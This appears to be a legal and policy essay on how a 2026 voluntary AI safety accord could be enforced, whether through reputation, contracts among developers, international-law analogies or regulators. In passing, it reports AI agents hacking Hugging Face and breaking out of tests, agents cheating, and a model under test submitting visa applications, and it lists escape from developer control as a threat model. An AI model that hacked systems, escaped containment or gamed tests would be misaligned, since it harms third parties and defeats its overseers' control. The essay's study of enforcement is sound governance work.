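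To punish the breach itself, outsiders need to know what a company promised and whether it kept the promise. The Cato Institute has criticised the White House on this point. According to the headline of its *Cato’s Londoño*, about an earlier scheme, a voluntary testing framework that nobody publishes "won't reassure anyone". The accord is public, but the roadmap is the only item with a deadline that the companies have specifically promised to announce.

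OpenAI's recent conduct offers some evidence for and against relying on reputation. The day before the signing, the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported, though no rival had the right to demand it. But Duball writes that *The New York Times* found that staff warnings about security had gone unheeded months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Concern for its reputation may have made OpenAI more careful after the hack, when it was under public scrutiny, but did not make it careful enough beforehand.

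The public may also blame the whole industry for one company's failure. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society. If an accident at one company damages the reputation of all six, the company responsible suffers only part of the harm. The other five then have a reason to watch it, but the accord gives them no way to do so.

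Customers can be more demanding than the general public. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give "the American people and our customers confidence" in the technology, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). A large customer could ask to see an audit before buying, or write safety terms into its contract and sue if the developer broke them. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) warned employers that the accord names no auditors and isn't legally binding. But customers mainly want a product that is reliable and safe for them. A filter against biological weapons protects other people, and some customers would prefer a model that refused fewer requests.

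The threat of legislation could also make companies keep their promises, if they believed that a breach would bring stricter rules. State lawmakers have given them some reason to believe this. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) says that recent cases of AI agents cheating and hacking should serve as "a warning shot to us all". The federal threat is weaker. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A new law would also apply to every developer, including those that had kept their promises, so a developer tempted to cheat might reason that its rivals' behaviour would bring about the law anyway.

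Lawsuits add some pressure. Duball reported that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack and that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But these claims are about harm, and people could bring them whether or not the companies had signed an accord.

### Can a developer count on its rivals?

The main objection to parallel promises is that they don't assure a developer that its rivals will comply. Under the accord, OpenAI's auditor reports to OpenAI's board, and Google has no right to see the report. A May 2026 commentary in Fortune argued that internal governance cannot solve an external problem, and that a company that slows down when a rival does not has "simply lost ground". In the five-developer example, a developer that thinks each rival is 50% likely to comply will not comply itself, even if it has no race gain, because its own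 choice is too unlikely to decide the outcome.

Supporters can reply that much of what the companies promised does not depend on their rivals. If OpenAI stops its agents from breaking out of a test, it protects the companies that they would have hacked, whatever Google does. The threshold for that benefit is one. Rugaber and colleagues noted that some of the accord's measures were things these companies were already doing or had already promised, which suggests that they are worth the cost to a company acting alone. (It also suggests that the accord may change little.)

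Even when a benefit depends on several developers complying, a promise can help without giving rivals a right to demand compliance. In an assurance problem, a developer needs only a good reason to expect that enough others will comply. Companies with the same deadlines can watch one another take less burdensome steps before they take more burdensome ones. If they also published their auditors' findings, a developer might raise its estimate of the chance that each rival will comply from 50% to 70%, which is enough to make complying the better choice in the example.

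That reply is convincing only when the race gain is small. A promise to slow down probably comes with a large race gain, because a company that keeps going while its rivals hold back could take their customers. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may build, although the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace only 17 days before the signing. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

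## The view that the developers should enforce the agreement against one another

When developers make separate promises, none of them gains the right to insist that its rivals slow down too. On the second view, they should therefore make their commitments to one another, so that any of them could act against a developer that broke its word.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out a scheme of this kind at the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023. If one developer's model proves dangerous, every developer stops work on similar models. The scheme has five steps:

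1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find flaws in software or develop new biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
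5. Developers resume work only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

A pause also restricts access to similar models that are already on the market and stops the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett did not specify how badly a model must fail, or how similar another model must be, before developers must pause. Developers would have to settle both points before signing the agreement, because otherwise nobody could prove a breach.

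The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who enforces the pause.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
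| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The pausing agreement is a contract among the developers. Each promises to hire a third party to test its models, to notify the others if a model fails, and to pause until the safety thresholds are met. The developers monitor one another, and any that breaks the contract pays a penalty. An independent arbitrator, perhaps a panel of experts, settles disputes.

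Alaga and Schuett thought this would work better than public pressure, but they preferred the versions with a mutual auditor or a regulator. They doubted that developers would sign a binding contract, and thought democratic institutions should be involved if a model seriously threatened public safety. They also warned that a developer could break the contract and pay the penalty, unless the penalty was prohibitively large.

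In a variation, pausing would be a condition of membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Each developer would make its promise to the Forum, and Alaga and Schuett thought this would avoid the antitrust risk of an agreement between rivals. But people who separately accept an organisation's rules can owe duties to one another. In 1894, the yacht *Satanita* sank the *Valkyrie* at a regatta. Each owner had written to the club's secretary promising to obey the rules, one of which made anyone who broke them liable for all the damage. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), the House of Lords held that the owners had a contract with one another, so the *Valkyrie*'s owner could claim under it.

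### Why rivals might make good enforcers

A developer that keeps the agreement while a rival breaks it may lose both customers and the agreement's safety benefit. A regulator or an auditor suffers neither loss directly, so it has less reason to pursue a breach quickly.

Rivals are also well informed, because researchers move between developers and the companies buy similar chips and study each other's products closely. They may recognise signs of an undeclared training run that an outsider would miss. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts who rated proposals for AI companies from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The proposal that labs scrutinise one another scored 0.7, one of the lowest ratings. Respondents from the labs rated it higher (1.2) than those from academia (0.3) or civil society (0.2), although the difference was not statistically significant.

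A rival with a contract can also go to an arbitrator whatever the government thinks. This would avoid a problem that Alaga and Schuett feared, in which a regulator might not enforce a pause because its government expected it to be friendly to industry. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a contract could be enforced against developers that no single regulator controls.

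However, a rival's motives are commercial. Alaga and Schuett point out that a developer might dishonestly trigger a pause, either to delay its competitors if it is leading or to catch up if it is behind. A developer that is secretly breaking the agreement also has a reason not to report others. Leaving the tests to an auditor would reduce the risk of dishonest pauses, since a rival could demand a pause only after a failed test, but it wouldn't make a reluctant rival complain.

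### What five signatories would owe one another

Suppose that the five developers from the earlier example, A to E, all sign an agreement to pause training, and that four must comply for the safety benefit to exist. The benefit is again worth 10 to each developer, and complying costs 3.

In their agreement, each developer could promise only to pause its own training, or all five could promise that at least four of them will pause. The difference matters a good deal under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute.

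If each developer promises only its own pause, the promises are *several*, and only A is liable if A keeps training. If the developers all promise the same performance, each is bound for the whole of it, just as each of two tenants who sign one lease may have to pay the entire rent. Their duty is *joint* unless they show a different intention. A claimant traditionally had to sue joint promisors together, but statutes in most American states have made some or all joint duties *joint and several*, so a claimant can sue any one promisor for the whole. The Restatement presumes that people who make a promise to the same person are promising the same performance, so developers that want to answer only for themselves should say so.

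Similar rules apply to the developers that receive a promise. If A owes a single performance to B, C, D and E, their right is normally joint, and A can object to a judgment unless all four are parties to the case. If one of them refuses to sue, the others can add it as a defendant, so its refusal needn't block the case. The rule also doesn't apply if the developers' interests are distinct. The interests of rival companies probably are, since each has spent its own money and may lose its own customers. It would still be safer to write into the agreement that any signatory can enforce it alone.

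Claims would be easier to win if each developer promised that enough developers would pause. If A and B both kept training, A couldn't then excuse itself by blaming B. But every signatory would be guaranteeing its rivals' behaviour, which few companies would accept. It is more realistic for each developer to promise only that it will pause its own training, and the rest of the example assumes this.

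### What a claimant could recover

Suppose A and B keep training while C, D and E pause. Only three developers comply, so the benefit is lost. C loses 3, whereas it would have gained 7 overall if everyone had kept the agreement.

Contract damages normally aim to put the claimant where performance would have put it. For C, that means 10, the difference between 7 and −3, and the three claimants together have lost 30. These losses are hard to prove because the lost benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, and American courts award damages only for losses that the claimant proves with reasonable certainty.

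C could instead claim its wasted cost, for which it has invoices and payroll records. The three claimants could recover 9 in total, so A and B would pay 4.5 each if they split the bill. That might be enough to deter a breach. In the version with a race gain of 9, a pivotal developer gains only 2 by breaking its promise, so it would comply if it expected to be caught and sued. But if A alone breaks the agreement, the other four still get the benefit, so their money isn't wasted and A would owe nothing under this measure, even though it had saved 3 and gained 9.

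The developers could also fix the damages in advance. A sum above 12 would make complying the better choice for every developer whatever the others did, provided that the compliant developers could collect it. They might ask for deposits so that nobody had to sue for the money. American courts won't enforce such a term if the sum is unreasonably large compared with the loss that the parties expected or suffered. They allow for losses that are hard to prove, which would help the developers, but a payment of 13 for a breach that caused no loss could look like a punishment. English courts are more flexible. Since *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in performance, and that interest may go beyond compensation.

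Money paid by A to C does not help the people the pause was meant to protect. A court order requiring A to keep its promise would be much better for them. Courts are more willing to order a company not to do something than to order it to carry out a complicated programme that they would have to supervise. A promise not to train models above a certain size is therefore easier to enforce by court order than a promise to do good safety research.

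An order also has to come in time. Training may finish before a trial begins, so C would need a temporary order within days or weeks. C would have to show an American federal court that it was likely to suffer irreparable harm while it waited for the trial. An agreement could reduce this delay by naming an emergency arbitrator.

### One, two and three breaches

Whether one developer can enforce a benefit that several must produce depends on how many have broken the agreement.

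| Developers in breach | Developers complying | Safety benefit | If one more developer had complied | Effect of an order against one developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Exists | No change to the benefit | Adds a spare complier |
| 2 | 3 | Lost | The benefit would exist | Restores the benefit |
| 3 | 2 | Lost | The benefit would still be lost | Restores nothing |

If only A breaks the agreement, nobody loses the benefit. An order against A would still be worth something, because the benefit now depends on all four of the others complying. Suppose that each developer that tries to comply has a 5% chance of failing by accident. Four developers all succeed about 81% of the time, but with five, at least four succeed about 98% of the time. Bringing A back into compliance is therefore worth about 1.6 to each of the others.

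If A and B both break the agreement, each breach causes the loss of the benefit, since compliance by either would have secured it. A can object that its breach would have been harmless if B had complied, but B can make the same objection about A. C can restore the whole benefit by getting an order against either one.

If A, B and C break the agreement, an order against A alone leaves only three developers complying, which is too few for D to benefit. D needs orders against two of the three. It can sue them all in one case without E's help, so one party can still secure the benefit alone, as long as it can get orders against enough of the developers in breach.

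This gets harder as more developers breach the agreement. If four did, the only innocent developer would need three orders. If the fifth did too, nobody would be in a good position to sue, because a party that has seriously broken a contract usually can't demand that the others perform it.

Developers can benefit from enforcement without paying for it. Suppose each order costs 4 in legal fees. If A and B are in breach, each of the other three would gain by suing but would prefer that another did. With three breaches, D would have to spend 8 to recover a benefit worth 10 to it, and if it won only one of its claims, it would gain nothing. Sharing legal costs under the agreement would remove much of this problem.

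### When no single breach made the difference

If A, B and C all breach the agreement, each can truthfully tell an arbitrator that its own compliance would not have saved the benefit. If that excuse worked, three developers could destroy the benefit together without having to pay for it, even though two developers who did the same would have to pay.

Under American accident law, a person can be a cause of harm that would have happened without them. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) describes three people who carelessly lean on a parked car at the same moment and send it down a mountainside. Any two of them would have been enough, yet each counts as a cause. The UK Supreme Court used a similar example in *FCA v Arch* (2021), a dispute over insurance for pandemic losses. If twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 could have done it, the judges thought it reasonable to call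 each person's push a cause.

Neither authority settles a claim between developers. The first concerns physical harm, and the second depended on what particular insurance policies covered. A's lawyers could argue that contract damages should put D in the position it would have been in if A had performed, and that D would still have had no benefit. The safest course is to rule out this argument in the contract, either by fixing a sum for each breach or by stating that no signatory can rely on another's breach as an excuse.

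A claimant that can't prove any loss may still have a case. Under the Restatement of Contracts, any breach entitles it to at least a token sum, and English judges have sometimes gone much further. Lord Cairns wrote in *Doherty v Allman* (1878) that when parties have agreed not to do something, a court should ordinarily hold them to it without weighing the harm. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), a double agent had published a memoir in breach of his contract with the Crown. The Crown had lost no money, but the House of Lords let it claim the royalties his publisher still owed him. A similar award against A would take away its gain from the race even if the other four developers had lost nothing, though the judges meant this remedy for exceptional cases.

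*Beswick v Beswick* (1968) is the closest case to a safety agreement. A coal merchant handed his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow £5 a week after his death. The nephew stopped paying. The widow couldn't sue on her own behalf because she wasn't a party to the contract, but she could sue as administrator of her husband's estate. The estate had lost nothing, so it could have recovered only a token sum in damages. The House of Lords considered that inadequate and ordered the nephew to pay the widow what he had promised. A party to a contract can therefore sometimes enforce a promise that benefits only someone else.

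American federal courts are stricter. They normally require irreparable harm before they order a party to perform a contract, and in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023) an appeals court held that a party can't sue in federal court over a breach that caused it no actual harm. Other federal appeals courts have been more willing to hear such cases. State courts and arbitrators don't have to follow the federal rule, which is another reason for developers to choose arbitration.

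### Interdependent obligations between states

States have long made agreements that work only if enough of them comply, and international law has rules about who can complain of a breach. These rules bind states, so they would apply to an agreement between OpenAI and Google only if the companies wrote equivalent terms into their contract.

The International Court of Justice considered A's excuse in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. The court held that a state can't escape responsibility by proving that its own efforts would have failed, partly because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. It found that Serbia had broken its obligation, but awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty.

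An obligation is interdependent if one party's breach undermines every other party's reason to perform it. Disarmament is the usual example. If five neighbouring states agree not to have nuclear weapons and one starts building them, the other four lose their main reason to go without them.

Under Article 60(2)(c) of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), any party except the offender may suspend the treaty with respect to itself after a serious breach that radically changes every party's position. The breach must either repudiate the treaty or violate a provision essential to its purpose. Suspension protects a state from being the only one to hold back, but doesn't make the offender comply.

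A second rule allows claims against the offender. It comes from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 42(b)(ii), when a breach radically changes the position of all the other states to which the duty is owed, each of them counts as injured. Each can demand that the breach stop, claim reparation for itself, and take countermeasures, such as withholding something it owes the offender.

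Lawyers have trouble deciding which duties count as interdependent (Urs, 2024, *The elusiveness of 'interdependent obligations'*). The five-developer example suggests why. If all five had to comply, a single breach would destroy the benefit, and the duty would clearly be interdependent. When four are enough, everyone still has a reason to comply after the first breach but not after the second. An agreement that released everyone after the first breach could lose a benefit that still existed. It would be better to let developers suspend performance only when fewer than four were complying.

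The threat of release can also deter a breach. If a single breach ended the agreement for everyone, A would lose 10 by leaving and save only 3, so it would stay if it gained nothing from the race. But each of the other four would lose 7 by carrying out the threat, and a false accusation could end the agreement.

The Vienna Convention makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect human beings, so a state can't suspend its duty to treat people decently because another state has broken the treaty. Developers could make a similar exception. A breach by Google might release OpenAI from a promise to slow down, but not from a promise to stop its agents from hacking other companies.

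### Duties owed to a whole group

Some treaties protect an interest that all the parties share, such as the prevention of torture. A government that tortures its own people breaches the treaty but may not injure any other state. If only injured states could complain, no state could act against such a breach. Article 48 of the Commission's articles therefore lets any party demand that the offender stop the breach and guarantee not to repeat it. That party can also claim reparation, but only on behalf of an injured state or the people whom the duty protects.

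The court applied this idea in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of mass torture, had been living in Senegal for two decades. Belgium complained that Senegal had breached the Convention against Torture by neither prosecuting nor extraditing him. The court held that Belgium didn't need a special interest to bring the case, because every party to the convention had a common interest in compliance. It ordered Senegal to submit the case for prosecution without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016.

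*The Gambia v. Myanmar* extended the principle. The Gambia sued in November 2019 on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, alleging that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia was not injured and had shown no individual legal interest, according to a summary by 39 Essex Chambers, a group of barristers. Bangladesh, which had received many refugees, was the more obvious claimant. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022), holding that Bangladesh's position did not affect the right of every other party to the convention to assert the common interest.

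On 19 November 2026 the court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. The judges disagreed mainly about evidence of genocidal intent, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), written on the day of the judgment. The court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and to compensate them. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), the court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. When the Commission wrote that part of Article 48 in 2001, it acknowledged that it was going beyond established law.

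The court will set the amount of compensation in a later phase, and Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done, according to IIMM's *ICJ*, a page by the United Nations investigators who collected evidence on Myanmar. The court also found that Myanmar had violated the court's 2020 order to preserve evidence. The Gambia got a hearing and a judgment because it had standing, but the court has no police force to enforce the judgment.

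The table compares what one party could claim under each of these rules with what it could claim under an ordinary contract.

| Rule | Who can act | What it can do | For whose benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, Article 60(2)(c) | Any party except the offender | Suspend its own performance | Its own |
| State responsibility, Article 42(b)(ii) | Every other state to which the offender owed the duty | Demand an end to the breach, claim reparation, take countermeasures | Its own |
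| State responsibility, Article 48 | Any state in the group, injured or not | Demand an end to the breach and guarantees, claim reparation | An injured state or the people protected |
| Ordinary contract | A party to which the offender made the promise | Claim damages, and sometimes an order to perform | Usually its own |

A safety agreement modelled on Article 48 would let any signatory demand compliance without proving a loss, and any damages would go to the people harmed or to a fund for their protection. Signatories would be less tempted to bring claims for profit, but rivals would also have less of the motive that made them attractive as enforcers, so the agreement might have to provide for their legal costs.

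Mutual enforcement would also multiply possible disputes. Five signatories that can each complain about the other four have 20 possible claims among them, and some would be attempts to harass a competitor. *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress* (2022) raises a similar concern. It supports The Gambia's standing but notes a possible need to balance common interests against a proliferation of disputes. A single arbitrator who heard all complaints about the same breach together could limit the number of disputes.

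The companies that signed such an agreement would still control it. Suppose safety becomes less valuable to the developers and b falls from 10 to 2. Each would lose 1 by complying even if all the others complied, and the five could agree to cancel the agreement. The public might lose a great deal, but nobody could object unless outsiders had rights of their own.

### Does a joint promise itself give each member standing?

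The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that people who commit themselves to something together can each demand that the others conform, even if no law or contract gives them that right. Her best-known example, from *Walking Together* (1990), is of two people out for a walk. If one draws far ahead without a word, the other is entitled to object, but a stranger who happened to be walking in the same direction would not be.

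Gilbert explains the difference with what she calls a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed with the others, and once everyone has done so, they are committed as a group. Because they made the commitment together, none of them can cancel it alone. In *Rights and Demands* (2018), she argues that the parties therefore owe one another the actions that conform to it. Someone who fails to conform withholds something that in a sense already belongs to the others, and any of them has standing to demand it or rebuke the offender.

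This kind of standing doesn't depend on having suffered a loss. If A alone breaks the five-developer agreement, B can object even though it still enjoys the full benefit. If A, B and C all break it, D can object to each of them, even if one more complier would have made no difference. On Gilbert's account, even a commitment that benefits nobody creates these rights. But they are rights to demand compliance and to rebuke, and a developer that ignored a rebuke might suffer only embarrassment.

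Michael Bratman, another philosopher of shared action, doubts that acting together creates obligations by itself. He argues in *Shared Intention and Mutual Obligation* that two people could share an intention to sing a duet and yet owe each other nothing, if each made clear that they might stop at any time. Bratman thinks that when people who act together do have obligations to each other, these usually come from an ordinary moral principle, such as the principle that we should not let down someone we have deliberately led to rely on us. Gilbert's account also implies that members of a price-fixing cartel owe it to one another to keep their prices high. She accepts that immoral agreements can create obligations of this kind, but holds that there may be stronger reasons not to fulfil them.

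The two accounts disagree about a developer that never relied on the agreement. Suppose B had already decided to pause for its own reasons and expected A to cheat. On Bratman's view, B may have little to complain about if A cheats, while C, which delayed a model because it trusted A, has a strong complaint. On Gilbert's view, both B and C can demand that A stop. Developers can avoid this dispute by writing into the contract that every signatory may demand compliance, whether or not it relied on the others.

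## The view that a public authority should enforce

Legal or moral rights that come from an agreement hold only against the developers that joined it, and those developers can agree to release one another from their commitments. Supporters of public enforcement want legislators to impose safety duties on every developer and an official body to enforce them.

### What an authority can do that a rival can't

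A law can bind developers that made no commitment. In the earlier example, five developers spent a total of 15 on biological filters and got no protection, because a sixth had not signed the agreement. A law could have bound the sixth if it was within the legislature's jurisdiction, which no contract among the other five could do.

An authority also doesn't need to have lost anything to enforce a commitment. If developer A alone breaks the five-developer agreement, the other four still enjoy its benefit and may be unable to prove any loss. A regulator would only have to prove that A broke the rule. It could then seek a fine based on what A gained, even if nobody else was worse off.

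The case for a public authority is strongest when several developers are in breach. When A, B and C all broke the agreement, D had to win two cases to restore the benefit, and D and E each had a reason to leave the suing to the other. A regulator can pursue all three with public money. At 4 per order, it would spend 12 to restore a benefit worth 50 to the five developers, not counting the benefit to the public. None of the three could escape an order by arguing that its own compliance would have made no difference, because each would have broken its own legal duty.

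Officials can also look for breaches. A private claimant usually needs evidence of a breach before a court will make the other side hand over documents, whereas legislators can let a regulator inspect a company that nobody has accused. Developers also can't cancel a law when it stops suiting them, the way they could cancel their own contract.

A law that binds everyone may require more compliance than the benefit depends on. With a threshold of four, the fifth developer's compliance costs 3 and adds nothing if the other four succeed, but it preserves the benefit if one of them fails by accident. With the 5% failure rate used earlier, requiring all five to comply raises the group's expected net benefit from about 28.7 to 33.9.

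### What supporters have proposed

The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July wanted the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic, which such tools would restrain, both endorsed the letter. The signers argued for giving government the means to act, but left open who would order a slowdown and what would happen to a company that refused.

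In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the tests showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

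Amodei said he had not asked for this sooner because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough for binding rules.

In September, Amodei turned from the release of models to the speed of development. Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators, and he wanted governments to require its rivals to do the same. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He also thought some kinds of coordination between developers on the pace of progress would need government support because of legal obstacles.

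In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside each developer.
- A "speed limit" would make a developer wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government would have power to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

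The length of the wait shows what a law might add to a company's own promise. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the law, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. If every developer must wait, none gains an advantage by going ahead, so each can accept a delay four to six times as long. The threshold model predicts that a developer that values safety and has competitors will ask for a rule it hasn't been willing to follow, which is what a sceptic could accuse Anthropic of doing.

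### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

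Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each developer periodically. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explained that developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

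The department could not then block the model on its own. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), it would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that nothing required the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

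This procedure would remove much of an authority's advantage over private claimants. The department would not have to show a loss of its own, but it would have to show that a particular model threatened an imminent disaster. Suppose three developers had each released a model without biological filters. Each could argue that blocking its model would achieve little while the other two remained available. A law that required filters would not allow that defence.

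Critics also questioned the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's bill set no standards for evaluators and let them certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected them to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The rival FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, has standards and licences for evaluators. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's bill gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. But Hashim found it better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research.

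Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted. In his statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said some of the ideas about pacing were too new. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite the section on state laws.

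A better defence of the court procedure than Cimino's is that an official who can block any model can also punish a company for its politics. In June, Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic had reason to worry about it. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to lift restrictions on military use of its models. But a court could guard against such punishment by reviewing an order soon after it is issued, without leaving a dangerous model on sale during the case.

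### Powers that already exist

Authorities in the United States and Europe can already enforce some safety duties.

| Authority | What it can enforce | Main sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The ban on deceiving consumers | Usually an order at first, then more than $50,000 for each violation of the order | In force |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | Disclosure, incident reports and the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
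| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties on general-purpose models under the AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

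The FTC can act when a company misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often done so over broken privacy promises. Facebook agreed to an FTC order in 2012, broke it, and paid $5 billion in 2019. An AI developer that advertised outside audits it had never commissioned could face a similar case. It would be harder to show that consumers chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to train the next one slowly. A developer can also openly withdraw a promise before breaking it, in which case it may not have deceived anyone. The Supreme Court also limited the FTC's power to recover money when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that one of the main provisions the agency sued under did not authorize it.

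California's SB 53 comes closer to enforcing safety promises. It applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

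New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the act close to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly, the sponsors of state frontier AI laws argued that the labs' race had made protecting the public more urgent.

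The EU's AI Act binds companies regardless of what they have promised. Developers of the most capable models must test and secure them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to meet these duties, but it must still meet them.

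A European fine of 3% of turnover grows with the company, whereas a $1 million penalty under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company the law fully covers, and far less for the largest ones. An attorney general might count several violations, but a developer that expected to win a large market by breaking its framework could still treat the fine as a minor expense.

All four authorities enforce each company's individual obligations, but none enforces agreements among companies. Suppose the five developers agreed to pause and Google kept training. California's attorney general couldn't sue Google for breaking that agreement, and could sue under SB 53 only if Google's published framework also contained the promise to pause.

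Developers could close this gap by each writing the same pause into their frameworks, which would turn a promise to rivals into a duty that the state could enforce. They could make the pause conditional on enough others pausing. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so Google could still drop the pause. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so a promise that appears only in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* may not be enforceable under the California law.

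### The task force's directive

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI but didn't say what powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the force's leaders include Clayton and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson. At least one member therefore heads an agency that can take a developer to court.

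Within a week it told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the cause was an Anthropic model under test that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated.

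AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) called the reporting mandatory but acknowledged that the administration had specified neither penalties nor an enforcement process. That leaves the directive's legal force in doubt. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. A task force also needs a legal basis for its orders. It could still pressure a company through government contracts or an investigation by one of its members' agencies.

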